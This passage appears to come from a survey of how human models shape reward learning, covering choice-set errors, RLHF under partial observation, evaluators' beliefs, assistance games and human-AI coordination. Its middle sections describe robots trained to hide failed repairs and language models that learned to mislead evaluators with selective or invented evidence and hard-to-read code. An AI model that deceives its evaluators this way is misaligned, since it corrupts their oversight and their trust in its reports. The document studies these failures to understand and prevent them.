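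*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses the environment in which to request each demonstration. After trying each environment in turn, it picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In simulations, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally useful reward function. The algorithm's guarantee still holds when the expert doesn't behave as modelled, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

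This is the kind of proportional result that Hong and colleagues hoped for, with rewards judged by the performance of the resulting policy, as Skalse and Abate would want. It assumes that the rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the weights have a known maximum size, and that the learner knows the dynamics of every environment. The result brings the two positions closer, but it wasn't tested with real people. The experts in the experiments were simulated and behaved as the model assumed.

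### Options the person never considered

Some modelling errors seem innocent but are large. A Boltzmann-rational model needs a choice set, the list of options from which the person chose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the learner gets this list wrong. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

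A numerical example shows that the details of the mistake matter. A shop sells peanuts in packs of 50, 100, 150 and 200 grams, all at the same price, with the two largest on a high shelf. The shopper likes peanuts, sees only the two smaller packs, and takes the 100 gram one. The robot is initially undecided whether each extra 50 grams is worth 1 or −1 to the shopper. It assumes the shopper is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

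| Packs that the robot thinks the shopper considered | Probability it then gives to "dislikes peanuts" |
|---|---|
| 50 and 100 grams (correct) | 27% |
| 50, 100, 150 and 200 grams | 73% |
| 100, 150 and 200 grams | 88% |

In the last row, the shopper appears to have taken the smallest pack available, so the robot's belief shifts strongly towards the opposite of the truth. Including the 50 gram pack weakens this shift, because someone who disliked peanuts would have taken that one. Seeing the same purchase again would only make the robot more confident.

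The error in the last row is not small by Hong and colleagues' measure either. The model gives a peanut lover a 9% chance of making the choice that this shopper always makes, which is a divergence of 2.4. That is about 1,800 times the divergence for the evaluators who answer at random 10% of the time.

Freedman and colleagues sorted mistakes about a person's choice set into five classes and simulated 24 cases of each, in gridworlds where a robot had to learn how much the person disliked lava and long journeys. Regret is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's true choice set.

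| Did the person consider the best option? | Robot's assumed choice set, compared with the true one | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some options missing and others added | 0.00 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Some options missing and others added | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The average of 2.06 comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7, and it is a rough estimate because there were only 24 cases. As the peanut example shows, such high regret can happen when the person overlooks the best option and the robot overlooks every option worse than the one the person chose.

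Mistakes about the choice set were nearly harmless when the person had considered the best option. In the first two rows, the person makes the same choice from either set, so swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that such mistakes cancel out on average if each is as likely as the same mistake with the sets swapped. In practice, mistakes in one direction may well be more common, since a robot can easily list options that would never occur to a person.

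In one example, a person takes the word "goal" to mean the end of the journey. The person considers only routes that finish at the goal, and demonstrates a long one that crosses lava. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so it assumes that the person rejected a route that avoided the lava but stopped elsewhere. This one reasonable misunderstanding leads the robot to learn a badly wrong reward function, with a regret of 0.67.

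Freedman and colleagues suggest designers should err towards a large choice set, which makes the worst class of mistake less likely. In the peanut example, this reduces the robot's confidence in the wrong answer from 88% to 73%, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. A robot can also notice when someone chooses an option that is not on its list, and fall back on a safe policy. It cannot detect in this way that its list includes an option the person never saw, so it would have to ask them what they thought their options were.

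## What if people misjudge what an AI system did or can do?

The shopper with the peanuts chose badly because two of the packs were out of sight. People who give feedback to an AI system may similarly misjudge what it did, because they saw only a summary or ran out of time. They may also misjudge what it can do, which matters when they evaluate a step whose result depends on later steps. Even if their preferences are sensible, the learner draws false conclusions from their answers if its human model assumes that they know the facts.

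In an early experiment, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand had learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Lang and colleagues cite this as a case of people misreading what they saw.

### Judging an evening by its report

Suppose a household robot washes the dishes while its owner is out, and may then try to repair a dripping tap. A successful repair is worth 10. A failed one is worth −5 because it ruins a spare part and the tap still drips. Leaving the tap alone is worth 0. The owner comes home and reads the robot's report, which may cover everything or leave out failures. An unreported failure is worth −6 because the owner dislikes it slightly more than a reported one. If the report doesn't mention the tap, the robot either didn't try to repair it or tried and failed.

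In the model of Lang and colleagues, the evaluator sees an observation o (here the report) instead of the trajectory s. The evaluator has a belief B(s | o), the probability they give to each trajectory after seeing o, and rates the observation by the return they expect:

perceived return of o = sum over trajectories s of B(s | o) × G(s)

where G(s) is the true return. They then choose between two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, with perceived returns in place of true ones. If the owner thinks that a silent report hides a failure half of the time, its perceived return is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3. A reported failure has a perceived return of −5. The owner therefore prefers the silent report 88% of the time.

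A standard learner assumes that the owner saw everything. When the silent report came from a hidden failure, the learner takes the 88% to mean that failing silently is worth 2 more than failing openly, although it is really worth 1 less. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if each trajectory always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the perceived return of every trajectory, up to an additive constant. Reinforcement learning then maximises how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator. So does DPO, which fits a policy to the same choices.

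The table shows the result if half of all repairs succeed.

| What the robot does about the tap | True average return | Average perceived return |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0 | −3 |
| Tries to repair it and reports the result | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries to repair it and reports only success | 2 | 3.5 |

RLHF selects the last policy. It would select honest reporting only if the owner were very suspicious. Leaving out failures looks better whenever a silent report is worth more than −5 to the owner, which is true until they think there is at least a 5/6 (about 83%) chance that it hides a failure. If the extra dislike of an unreported failure is r instead of 1, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), so the more the owner dislikes unreported failures, the less suspicious they need to be.

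A reasonable owner may never reach 83%. Suppose that, before reading the report, they think the robot is equally likely to leave the tap alone or to try the repair and hide any failure. By Bayes' rule, a silent report raises their probability of a hidden failure only to 33%. To reach 83%, they would have had to be at least 91% sure beforehand that the robot was trying repairs and hiding failures.

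The problem would disappear if the owner knew the robot's exact policy and reasoned perfectly. An owner who knows that the robot always tries and never reports failure will take every silent report to mean failure. Lang and colleagues prove that the average perceived return then equals the average true return for every policy, but they call this case unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

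The evaluator can overrate or underrate a trajectory. Lang and colleagues define a policy's overestimation error as the average amount by which the evaluator overrates its trajectories, counting the others as 0. The underestimation error is the same for underrating. They then define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher perceived return than the reference.
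- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return than the reference.

The robot that hides its failures is an example of deceptive inflation. The repair fails on half of the evenings, and on those evenings the owner overrates the result by 3. The average overestimation error is therefore 1.5, compared with 0 for honest reporting.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but instead uses all of it to go through the work in detail, which leaves the adviser better informed but the student without a plan.

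The robot does something similar if repairs succeed only 10% of the time and the owner is 90% sure that a silent report hides a failure. Leaving the tap alone is the best choice, worth 0, but to the owner it would look like −5.4. Trying the repair and reporting the result is worth −3.5, both in fact and to the owner. Trying and hiding failures looks like −3.9. RLHF therefore selects trying and reporting, even though the repair has a 90% chance of failing, because the owner rates a reported failure above a silent report.

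Making people more or less suspicious would not help here. If repairs succeed less than a third of the time, the best policy is to leave the tap alone, but RLHF will not learn it as long as a repair has any chance of success. When a robot hides its failures, a failed repair produces the same silent report as not trying, while a successful repair is visible, so the robot always looks better than one that never tries.

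The main theorem of Lang and colleagues concerns a policy that RLHF selects although it is not truly the best. If the trajectory determines the observation, and the truly best policy is not also one of those that look best, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the best one. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

perceived return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error

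The selected policy has a higher perceived return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation with a higher perceived return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true return is called overjustification.

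Much of this theorem follows from how its terms are defined, and it doesn't show how often RLHF goes wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate it more quantitatively in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. Compared with the best policy, the selected policy must gain at least as much from the evaluator's errors as it loses in true return. In the first tap example, it gains 1.5 and loses 0.5.

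Neither definition involves an intention to deceive. Training that rewards whatever the evaluator prefers is enough. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) also assumes no intention to deceive. In its model, a partly informed evaluator chooses between two systems, one that has the relevant information and one that can only produce a plausible answer. Any strategic behaviour comes from the reward for being chosen.

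An overrated policy can still be a good one. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF selects the best policy even though the evaluator overrates it, and others in which RLHF selects an inferior policy that the evaluator underrates.

Lang and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator can't avoid the problem by answering differently. In a household version, a robot can leave the plates dirty, rinse them in cold water or wash them in hot water. Both rinsed and washed plates look clean, but only washed ones are hygienic. The water heater sometimes fails, and then a hot wash leaves the plates visibly dirty. If the owner's answers give clean-looking plates the higher score, the robot rinses them in cold water, since that always makes them look clean. If dirty-looking plates get the higher score, it leaves them dirty. It never learns to wash them in hot water, which is the best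 policy as long as the heater rarely fails.

### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

Lang and colleagues studied simulated evaluators. The best evidence about real people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which measured how well people judged a language model's work before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The researchers knew the right answers. They recruited 35 people for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the code, and paid them more for correct judgements.

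They trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one fitted to users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and the other to people's judgements of the same kind of task. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Error rate after RLHF |
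|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, chatbot votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' work more often in all three cases, although the work was hardly more accurate than before. After the training in the second row, their judgments were less accurate than random guessing. Wen and colleagues also found that, on questions the model got wrong both before and after this training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, the corresponding share rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and they wrote code that was harder to read.

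Nobody designed the training to produce misleading answers, so the result fits the definition of deceptive inflation well. It also goes beyond the framework of Lang and colleagues, who assume that the agent cannot directly tell the evaluator what happened. In this experiment, the evaluators saw the model's own arguments. The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, because the models were small (about 7 billion parameters), the time limits were strict, and the reward in the programming task was a script that copied one of the evaluators' known weaknesses.

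### What remains unknown when the belief is known

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because its human model assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Suppose the learner instead knows exactly what the owner of the robot saw and believed. It can then work out from the owner's choices that a silent report has a perceived return of −3, and that

0.5 × (value of leaving the tap alone) + 0.5 × (value of a hidden failure) = −3

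The true values are 0 and −6, but −6 and 0 also satisfy the equation. A learner that settled on the second pair would still train the robot to try the repair and hide failures, because it would expect an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Further comparisons of reports can't rule out the second pair. Lang and colleagues find the same problem with successful repairs, which look the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent would have reported a failure.

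They call what the choices leave open the ambiguity of the return. It consists of every function G′ on trajectories that meets two conditions:

1. Some step-by-step reward function has G′ as its return.
2. The average of G′ under the evaluator's belief is 0 for every observation.

Adding such a function to the true return would not change any choice. In the example, G′ is −6 for leaving the tap alone and +6 for a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues prove that a learner with unlimited comparisons and the correct belief can identify the true return, up to a constant, only if no function other than zero meets both conditions.

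Reward shaping also leaves many reward functions that fit, but they all have the same best policy in the environment where the learner learned them. The functions that remain possible here can have different best policies. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a return function that fits the choices perfectly leads to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

The first condition sometimes removes the ambiguity. Suppose the robot can also try to clean the cooker hood's filter. A clean filter is worth 5, and a failed attempt is worth −1. The robot always reports a failure but normally doesn't mention a success. It can add a long account of a successful clean, but the account is worth −1 because it wastes the owner's time. If the report doesn't mention the filter, the robot either cleaned it or didn't try.

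If half of all attempts succeed, the best policy is to clean the filter without giving the long account. This policy is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. A trusting owner who is 90% sure that silence means a clean filter perceives silence as worth 4.5, so standard RLHF selects a robot that never touches the filter. A sceptical owner who is only 10% sure perceives silence as worth 0.5, so RLHF selects a robot that gives the long account.

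A learner that knows the owner's belief can do better here. On other evenings, the owner can be sure that the robot stopped work, so comparisons with those evenings show that stopping is worth 0. The learner can then solve 0.9x + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 and find that a clean filter is worth 5. It has no such evidence for the tap, because every evening without a repair looks like one with a hidden failure.

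Lang and colleagues tested four cases with the payoffs used here. Their cases involved software installations, which the table replaces with household repairs.

| Case | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap: 50% of repairs succeed, owner 50% sure that silence hides a failure | Tries, hides failures | Tries, hides failures | Tries, reports the result |
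| Tap: 10% of repairs succeed, owner 90% sure that silence hides a failure | Tries, reports the result | Leaves the tap alone | Leaves the tap alone |
| Filter: owner 90% sure that silence means success | Leaves the filter dirty | Cleans it, no long account | Cleans it, no long account |
| Filter: owner 10% sure that silence means success | Cleans it, writes the long account | Cleans it, no long account | Cleans it, no long account |

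Modelling the belief led to the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF failed in all four. The theory explains only the two filter cases. Both tap cases are ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. The conditions were also ideal, since a simulated evaluator supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories and the learner received the evaluator's exact beliefs.

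Nobody will know a real person's beliefs that precisely. If there is no ambiguity, however, small errors in the assumed belief do limited harm. Lang and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small error ρ,

error in the learned return ≤ ρ × (size of the true return) × constant

where the constant depends on how much the evaluator's beliefs reveal about the return. If the learner assumes that the trusting owner is 85% sure instead of 90%, it values a clean filter at 4.5/0.85 = 5.3 instead of 5. But if it assumes that the sceptical owner is 5% sure instead of 10%, it gets 0.5/0.05 = 10, which is twice the true value. The owner's low expectation of success makes their choices weak evidence about what success is worth, so an error of the same size does more damage.

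The guarantee is proportional, like the more encouraging theorem of Hong and colleagues about misspecified human models, and it also requires that the data single out one answer. Where the beliefs would come from is less clear. Beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms a belief about every possible course of events in a complex environment, as Lang and colleagues point out. They suggest modelling what people expect about the features they care about. Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand do not transfer to open-ended tasks, where an agent may do almost anything.

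### Judging a step by what comes next

How an owner reads a silent report depends partly on how skilled they think the robot is. With the same initial views about its honesty as before, an owner who thinks half of all repairs succeed gives a hidden failure a probability of 33%, while one who thinks 90% succeed gives it only 9%. An owner who overrates the robot's skill is therefore easier to mislead about what it did.

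People's beliefs about an AI system's abilities can distort their feedback even when nothing is hidden from them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem and illustrates it with a road beside a cliff. Suppose an evaluator compares two clips of a self-driving car at a fork. In one, the car turns onto the short cliff road, and in the other, it takes a longer road inland. Both clips end just after the turn. Arriving by the cliff road is worth 5, arriving by the inland road is worth 3, and going over the edge is worth −20.

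Which turn is better depends on how well the car drives. If it never leaves the road, the cliff road is worth 2 more than the inland road. If it goes over the edge 20% of the time, the cliff road is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, which is 3 less than the inland road. The usual human models ignore the evaluator's opinion of how well the car drives. Some assume that people add up the rewards within each clip. Neither clip contains any reward, so these models predict that the evaluator is equally likely to pick either road. Others assume that people judge an action by its value if the agent acts optimally from then on, so they predict that the evaluator picks the cliff road 88% of the time.

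Dandekar and colleagues propose that people judge an agent's actions by what they believe it will do next. The Bradley–Terry formula then compares the returns the evaluator expects after each action, given that belief. Two evaluators with the same preferences about arriving and crashing can therefore choose differently. One who trusts the car completely picks the cliff road 88% of the time, while one who expects it to crash 20% of the time picks that road only 5% of the time.

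Either belief can do harm if it is wrong. If the evaluator trusts the car too much, the car learns to take the cliff road and earns an average of 0 instead of 3. A perfectly competent car learns to go inland if the evaluator trusts it too little, and earns 3 instead of 5.

A learner can also mistake the evaluator's belief for a preference, as with the driver who waited to merge. If the evaluator expects crashes but the learner assumes they expect perfect driving, the learner concludes that they value a safe trip along the cliff at 0 instead of 5. The car will then avoid the cliff road even after it has learned to drive there safely.

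Which beliefs should evaluators have? Dandekar and colleagues compare the evaluator's beliefs with an ideal set, roughly those that match what the agent can achieve. They prove that the lost return is at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where δ measures the mismatch between the two and γ is the discount factor. The form of the bound is easy to understand. If a false belief can cost at most δ at any one decision, and it can do so at every step, the total is at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − γ). For a cost of 0.3 per decision, this is 3 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 30 with a factor of 0.99. The bound is therefore loose for a journey with only one dangerous fork, but more realistic for an agent that relies on a skill it lacks all day.

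In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that it was often worse for evaluators to assume that the agent would act optimally. An agent trained to begin plans that only a better agent could finish will keep failing at them, so the assumption can do harm even though it can seem harmless, or even like a way to set a high standard.

The ideal is hard to apply during training because the agent's abilities change. Evaluators see the agent as it is now, but their answers shape a later version. For example, a person who correctly judges that the car would currently go over the edge may teach it to avoid a road that it could soon have handled.

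### Priming people to trust or doubt an agent

To test whether real evaluators take an agent's abilities into account, Dandekar and colleagues primed people's beliefs about those abilities before asking for their preferences. One group was led to think highly of the agent's abilities, another was led to think poorly of them, and a control group received no priming. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed the answers of 46 per group.

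The preferences of the two primed groups differed, with a p-value of 0.015. If priming had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 1.5% of the time. The effect size, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.31. This measure compares every member of one group with every member of the other. It is the share of pairs in which the member of the first group scores higher, minus the share in which the member of the second group does. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.31 means that the member of the first group scores higher in about 66% of pairs and the member of the second in about 34%. By a common rule of thumb, this is just below a medium effect.

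Neither primed group differed significantly from the control group. The study therefore supports the claim that beliefs about ability affect preferences, but it does not show whether raising or lowering people's expectations had more influence. It also does not show what evaluators assume when they are told nothing about ability, as is usual in RLHF. The three analysed groups contain 138 people, little more than half of those recruited, which makes the result less secure, particularly if priming affected who remained in the analysis.

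The experiment measured only preferences, so the argument that such shifts lead to worse policies depends on the bound and the simulations. A moderate change in people's answers may not matter if most comparisons have a clear winner, but it could decide the close ones.

The study also shows that developers can influence evaluators' beliefs with a simple intervention. They could use it to give evaluators a more accurate picture of the agent, for instance by showing them a fair sample of its successes and failures, or to obtain the preferences the developers want. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibrating people's beliefs from manipulating them. The theory supports only calibration, because its bound improves when beliefs get closer to the ideal ones.

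### Judging what a team of agents did

Both kinds of mistake should become more likely when several agents work together. Suppose five robots each send a silent report, and the owner correctly gives each report a 10% chance of hiding a failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one robot failed is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. So even if the owner is right to trust each robot, they may be wrong to trust the evening's work as a whole. The owner also has to judge each robot's abilities and how well the robots work together, as well as decide which one deserves the credit.

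Few studies have asked people to judge the joint output of several AI agents, and those that exist had other aims. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two evaluators compared answers from a single agent with answers from a team for 120 health queries, without knowing which was which. One preferred the team's answer in 66.7% of cases and the other in 68.3%, and they agreed on 110 queries. Neither had the clinical training to check the answers, so they may have agreed because the same things impressed them, not because they judged the answers correctly.

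*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) had people score the conversations of AI teams, mainly to check whether GPT-4o's scores were reasonable. These annotators could follow how the agents interacted, which people who see only the finished answer cannot. But this takes time and may be impractical for long tasks. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three experts spent 16.5, 19.5 and 22 hours judging the work of coding agents, then another 9.5 hours together settling their disagreements.

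Other agents could do the checking, but the evaluator must then know how reliable they are. *TeamBench* (2026) divided tasks among agents with separate roles, including verifying the result. The AI verifiers had a false-accept rate of 49%, so an evaluator who took their approval as proof of success would often be wrong. The study also included 40 sessions with human participants, 17 of which paired one person with two agents. It collected surveys about what went wrong in teams of three people, but not preferences for training the agents.

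None of these studies varied what people believed about the agents or how much of the team's work they could see. An experiment could vary both by telling evaluators different things about how often each agent had succeeded, and by showing them either the full record of the team's work or only the final report.

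## What goes wrong when an agent works beside a person it has modelled wrongly?

Evaluators judge what an agent has already done. A person who works beside an agent also reacts to it, and may behave differently because they know it is learning from them.

In an assistance game, the person and the assistant share a reward function that depends on a goal θ, which only the person knows. The assistant starts with a probability b(θ) for each possible goal. When the person takes an action a, the assistant updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

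new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a | θ)

Here P(a | θ) is the human model's probability that a person with goal θ would take that action.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a person showing a robot a route. The robot knows that it may use the pavement, but not whether it may cross the grass. Suppose it starts out 50% sure that the grass is allowed. If the grass is allowed and both routes are equally good, someone who only wants to arrive takes each route half the time. If the grass is not allowed, they always take the pavement. After seeing the person on the pavement, the robot lowers its probability that the grass is allowed to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or 33%.

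A person who knows that the robot is learning can help it by crossing the grass whenever that is allowed. Milli and Dragan call this person "pedagogic" and call someone who simply pursues the goal "literal". Here the person and the robot want the same outcome, so the person has a reason to teach. People who share a robot with others may instead act to mislead it.

A robot that expects teaching lowers its probability that the grass is allowed to 0 when it sees the person on the pavement. If the person is literal and the grass is allowed, they take the pavement half the time, and the robot then becomes certain of something false. The opposite mistake is milder, because a robot that takes a teacher literally lowers its probability to 33% instead of 0, so it is too unsure but still leans the right way.

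### Why it is riskier to expect a teacher

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game with a shared reward. From highest to lowest, with ties possible, the rewards are those of:

1. a teaching person and a robot that expects teaching
2. a teaching person and a robot that expects a literal person
3. a literal person and a robot that expects a literal person
4. a literal person and a robot that expects teaching

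The proof has three steps. A robot that expects teaching is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so pair 1 does at least as well as pair 2. A teacher adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person would, so pair 2 does at least as well as pair 3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so pair 3 does at least as well as pair 4.

Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also receive the learner's points, and they often went out of their way to step on several safe colours. A robot then had to infer which colours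 were safe.

As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, it was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that not everyone who tries to teach does so in the way the model predicts. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. At 90%, the robot that expected teaching would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

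A mixture of literal and teaching behaviour predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used it inferred the safe colours no more accurately. An example adapted from Milli and Dragan shows how this can happen. Three people want tea, and two of them fetch the teapot and one a mug. Six people want coffee, and two of them fetch a mug and four the grinder. An accurate model gives a coffee drinker a 1/3 chance of fetching a mug, and a poor one gives 2/3. Both give a tea drinker a 1/3 chance. The accurate model makes the nine recorded actions four times as probable. But if the robot assumes that tea and coffee are equally popular, the accurate model leaves it undecided about anyone who fetches a mug, while the poor model gives coffee a probability of 2/3, which is the true share of coffee drinkers among the people who fetched one.

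The poor model does better here only because its error cancels out the robot's false assumption about how popular the drinks are. Correcting one part of a human model can therefore make inferences worse if other parts are still wrong.

### One block that settles the goal

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a building-block example to show that a literal robot has its own weakness. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks. The person will add one more, and then the robot will add another. A wide design needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall design needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

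Let b be the robot's initial probability that the person wants the wide design. If the person places a block at the side, a literal robot reasons that they would certainly do this for the wide design and would do it half the time for the tall one. Its new probability for the wide design is

b / [b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b/(1 + b)

and even a perfectly rational person cannot push it higher. From 20% it rises only to 33%, so the robot puts its own block on top and spoils the wide design. If the person had started with a block on top, that would have spoiled it too. Whenever b is below 1/3, someone who wants the wide design has no way to get it.

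A robot that expects teaching avoids this. A teacher who wants the tall design starts with the top block, because that shows even a literal robot what is missing. The robot can then infer that a block at the side means the wide design. The teacher loses nothing by starting at the top, since either order completes the tall design. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal and the pair loses nothing by signalling, this one round of reasoning gives them the best possible joint strategy for the whole game. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

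Their payoffs also let us compare the two assumptions directly. The table gives the average reward, assuming that b is 20%, that this probability is accurate, and that the players choose without random error.

| | Robot expects a literal person | Robot expects a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Person is literal | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Person teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The rewards follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the lowest is 1.2. The ranking does not determine which robot to build, because the literal robot has the better worst case, while the robot that expects teaching does better on average if more than half of its users teach.

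In reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects teaching gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This is true for people who know the code, because they can get either design. But a literal person who wants the tall design will get the wrong one half the time. The paper's experiments are calculations on the block example without human participants, so they don't show how many people would use the code unprompted.

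The code is also somewhat fragile. If a literal robot starts with b below 1/3 and never makes a mistake, a teacher who wants the tall design does equally well with either order and has no reason to start at the top. The teacher otherwise prefers the top block only because they allow for the robot's occasional errors. The rarer those errors are, the more consistently the teacher must choose for one block at the side to be convincing.

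### Learning a code over many rounds

A person and an assistant who interact repeatedly could develop a code by trial and error. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this case. In each of T rounds, the person has a preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then learn their shared reward, which is between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but not in response to how they play.

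The measure of success is assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward achieved)

where the best pair is chosen in hindsight and α is the share of its reward that the players aim for. The algorithms achieve an α of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, with regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the best pair would earn 0.8 per round, the players are therefore guaranteed an average that approaches at least 0.51. Halving the remaining shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. It takes only four times as many if the players agree beforehand on how sequences of the person's actions will stand for policies of the assistant.

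The algorithms aim for 63% rather than 100% because there are so many pairs of policies to check. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid checking them all by using diminishing returns, since another response from the assistant adds less when its existing responses already serve the same preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share while keeping regret small, unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

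The person rarely changes policy, and the assistant adapts quickly when they do. The assistant needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it receives, so it needs no human model in the usual sense. But the guarantee assumes that the person follows a prescribed algorithm, which calculates a joint plan from all the person's past preferences and plays the person's part of it. This describes people even less realistically than Boltzmann rationality does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case of a long task with a single fixed goal, which is closer to what most household robots would face.

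### Agents that practised with copies of themselves

Developers usually train an agent with artificial partners before it meets a person. An agent that trains with a copy of itself learns to expect a partner who plays as it does. This works well in many competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. An agent that expects perfect play scores 7 instead of the 3 it expected when its opponent errs, but 1 instead of 8 when its teammate errs.

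They tested the idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, in which two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. They recorded pairs of people playing 12 to 17 games in each of five kitchens, and trained a network on half of the recordings to imitate the players. One agent then practised with this human model, a second with copies of itself, and a third in a small population of agents.

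In the main experiment, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than the self-trained agent (p = 0.01) and the agent from the population (p < 0.01). These results exclude 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over the self-trained agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

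The self-trained agents had developed rigid habits. In one kitchen, one agent used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another, an agent expected everyone to walk round the counter in one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around these habits, which would explain why the human model helped less with real people than in simulation.

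A human model can also make an agent worse if the agent relies on it too heavily. In a further simulation, Carroll and colleagues gave the imitation network to a planner, which chose its moves by assuming that its partner would always take the action the network rated most likely. They then paired the planner with a network trained on the other half of the recordings. The two players often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. The planner did well only when its model matched its partner exactly.

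Carroll and colleagues considered whether their main result had another explanation, that practice with an erratic partner exposes an agent to more situations, which might help whether or not the partner resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because the varied population had not helped, but it contained only three agents. Later researchers made much more use of variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in one of the same kitchens. Only CoMeDi, which had learned with partners that followed many different conventions, scored significantly higher than an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

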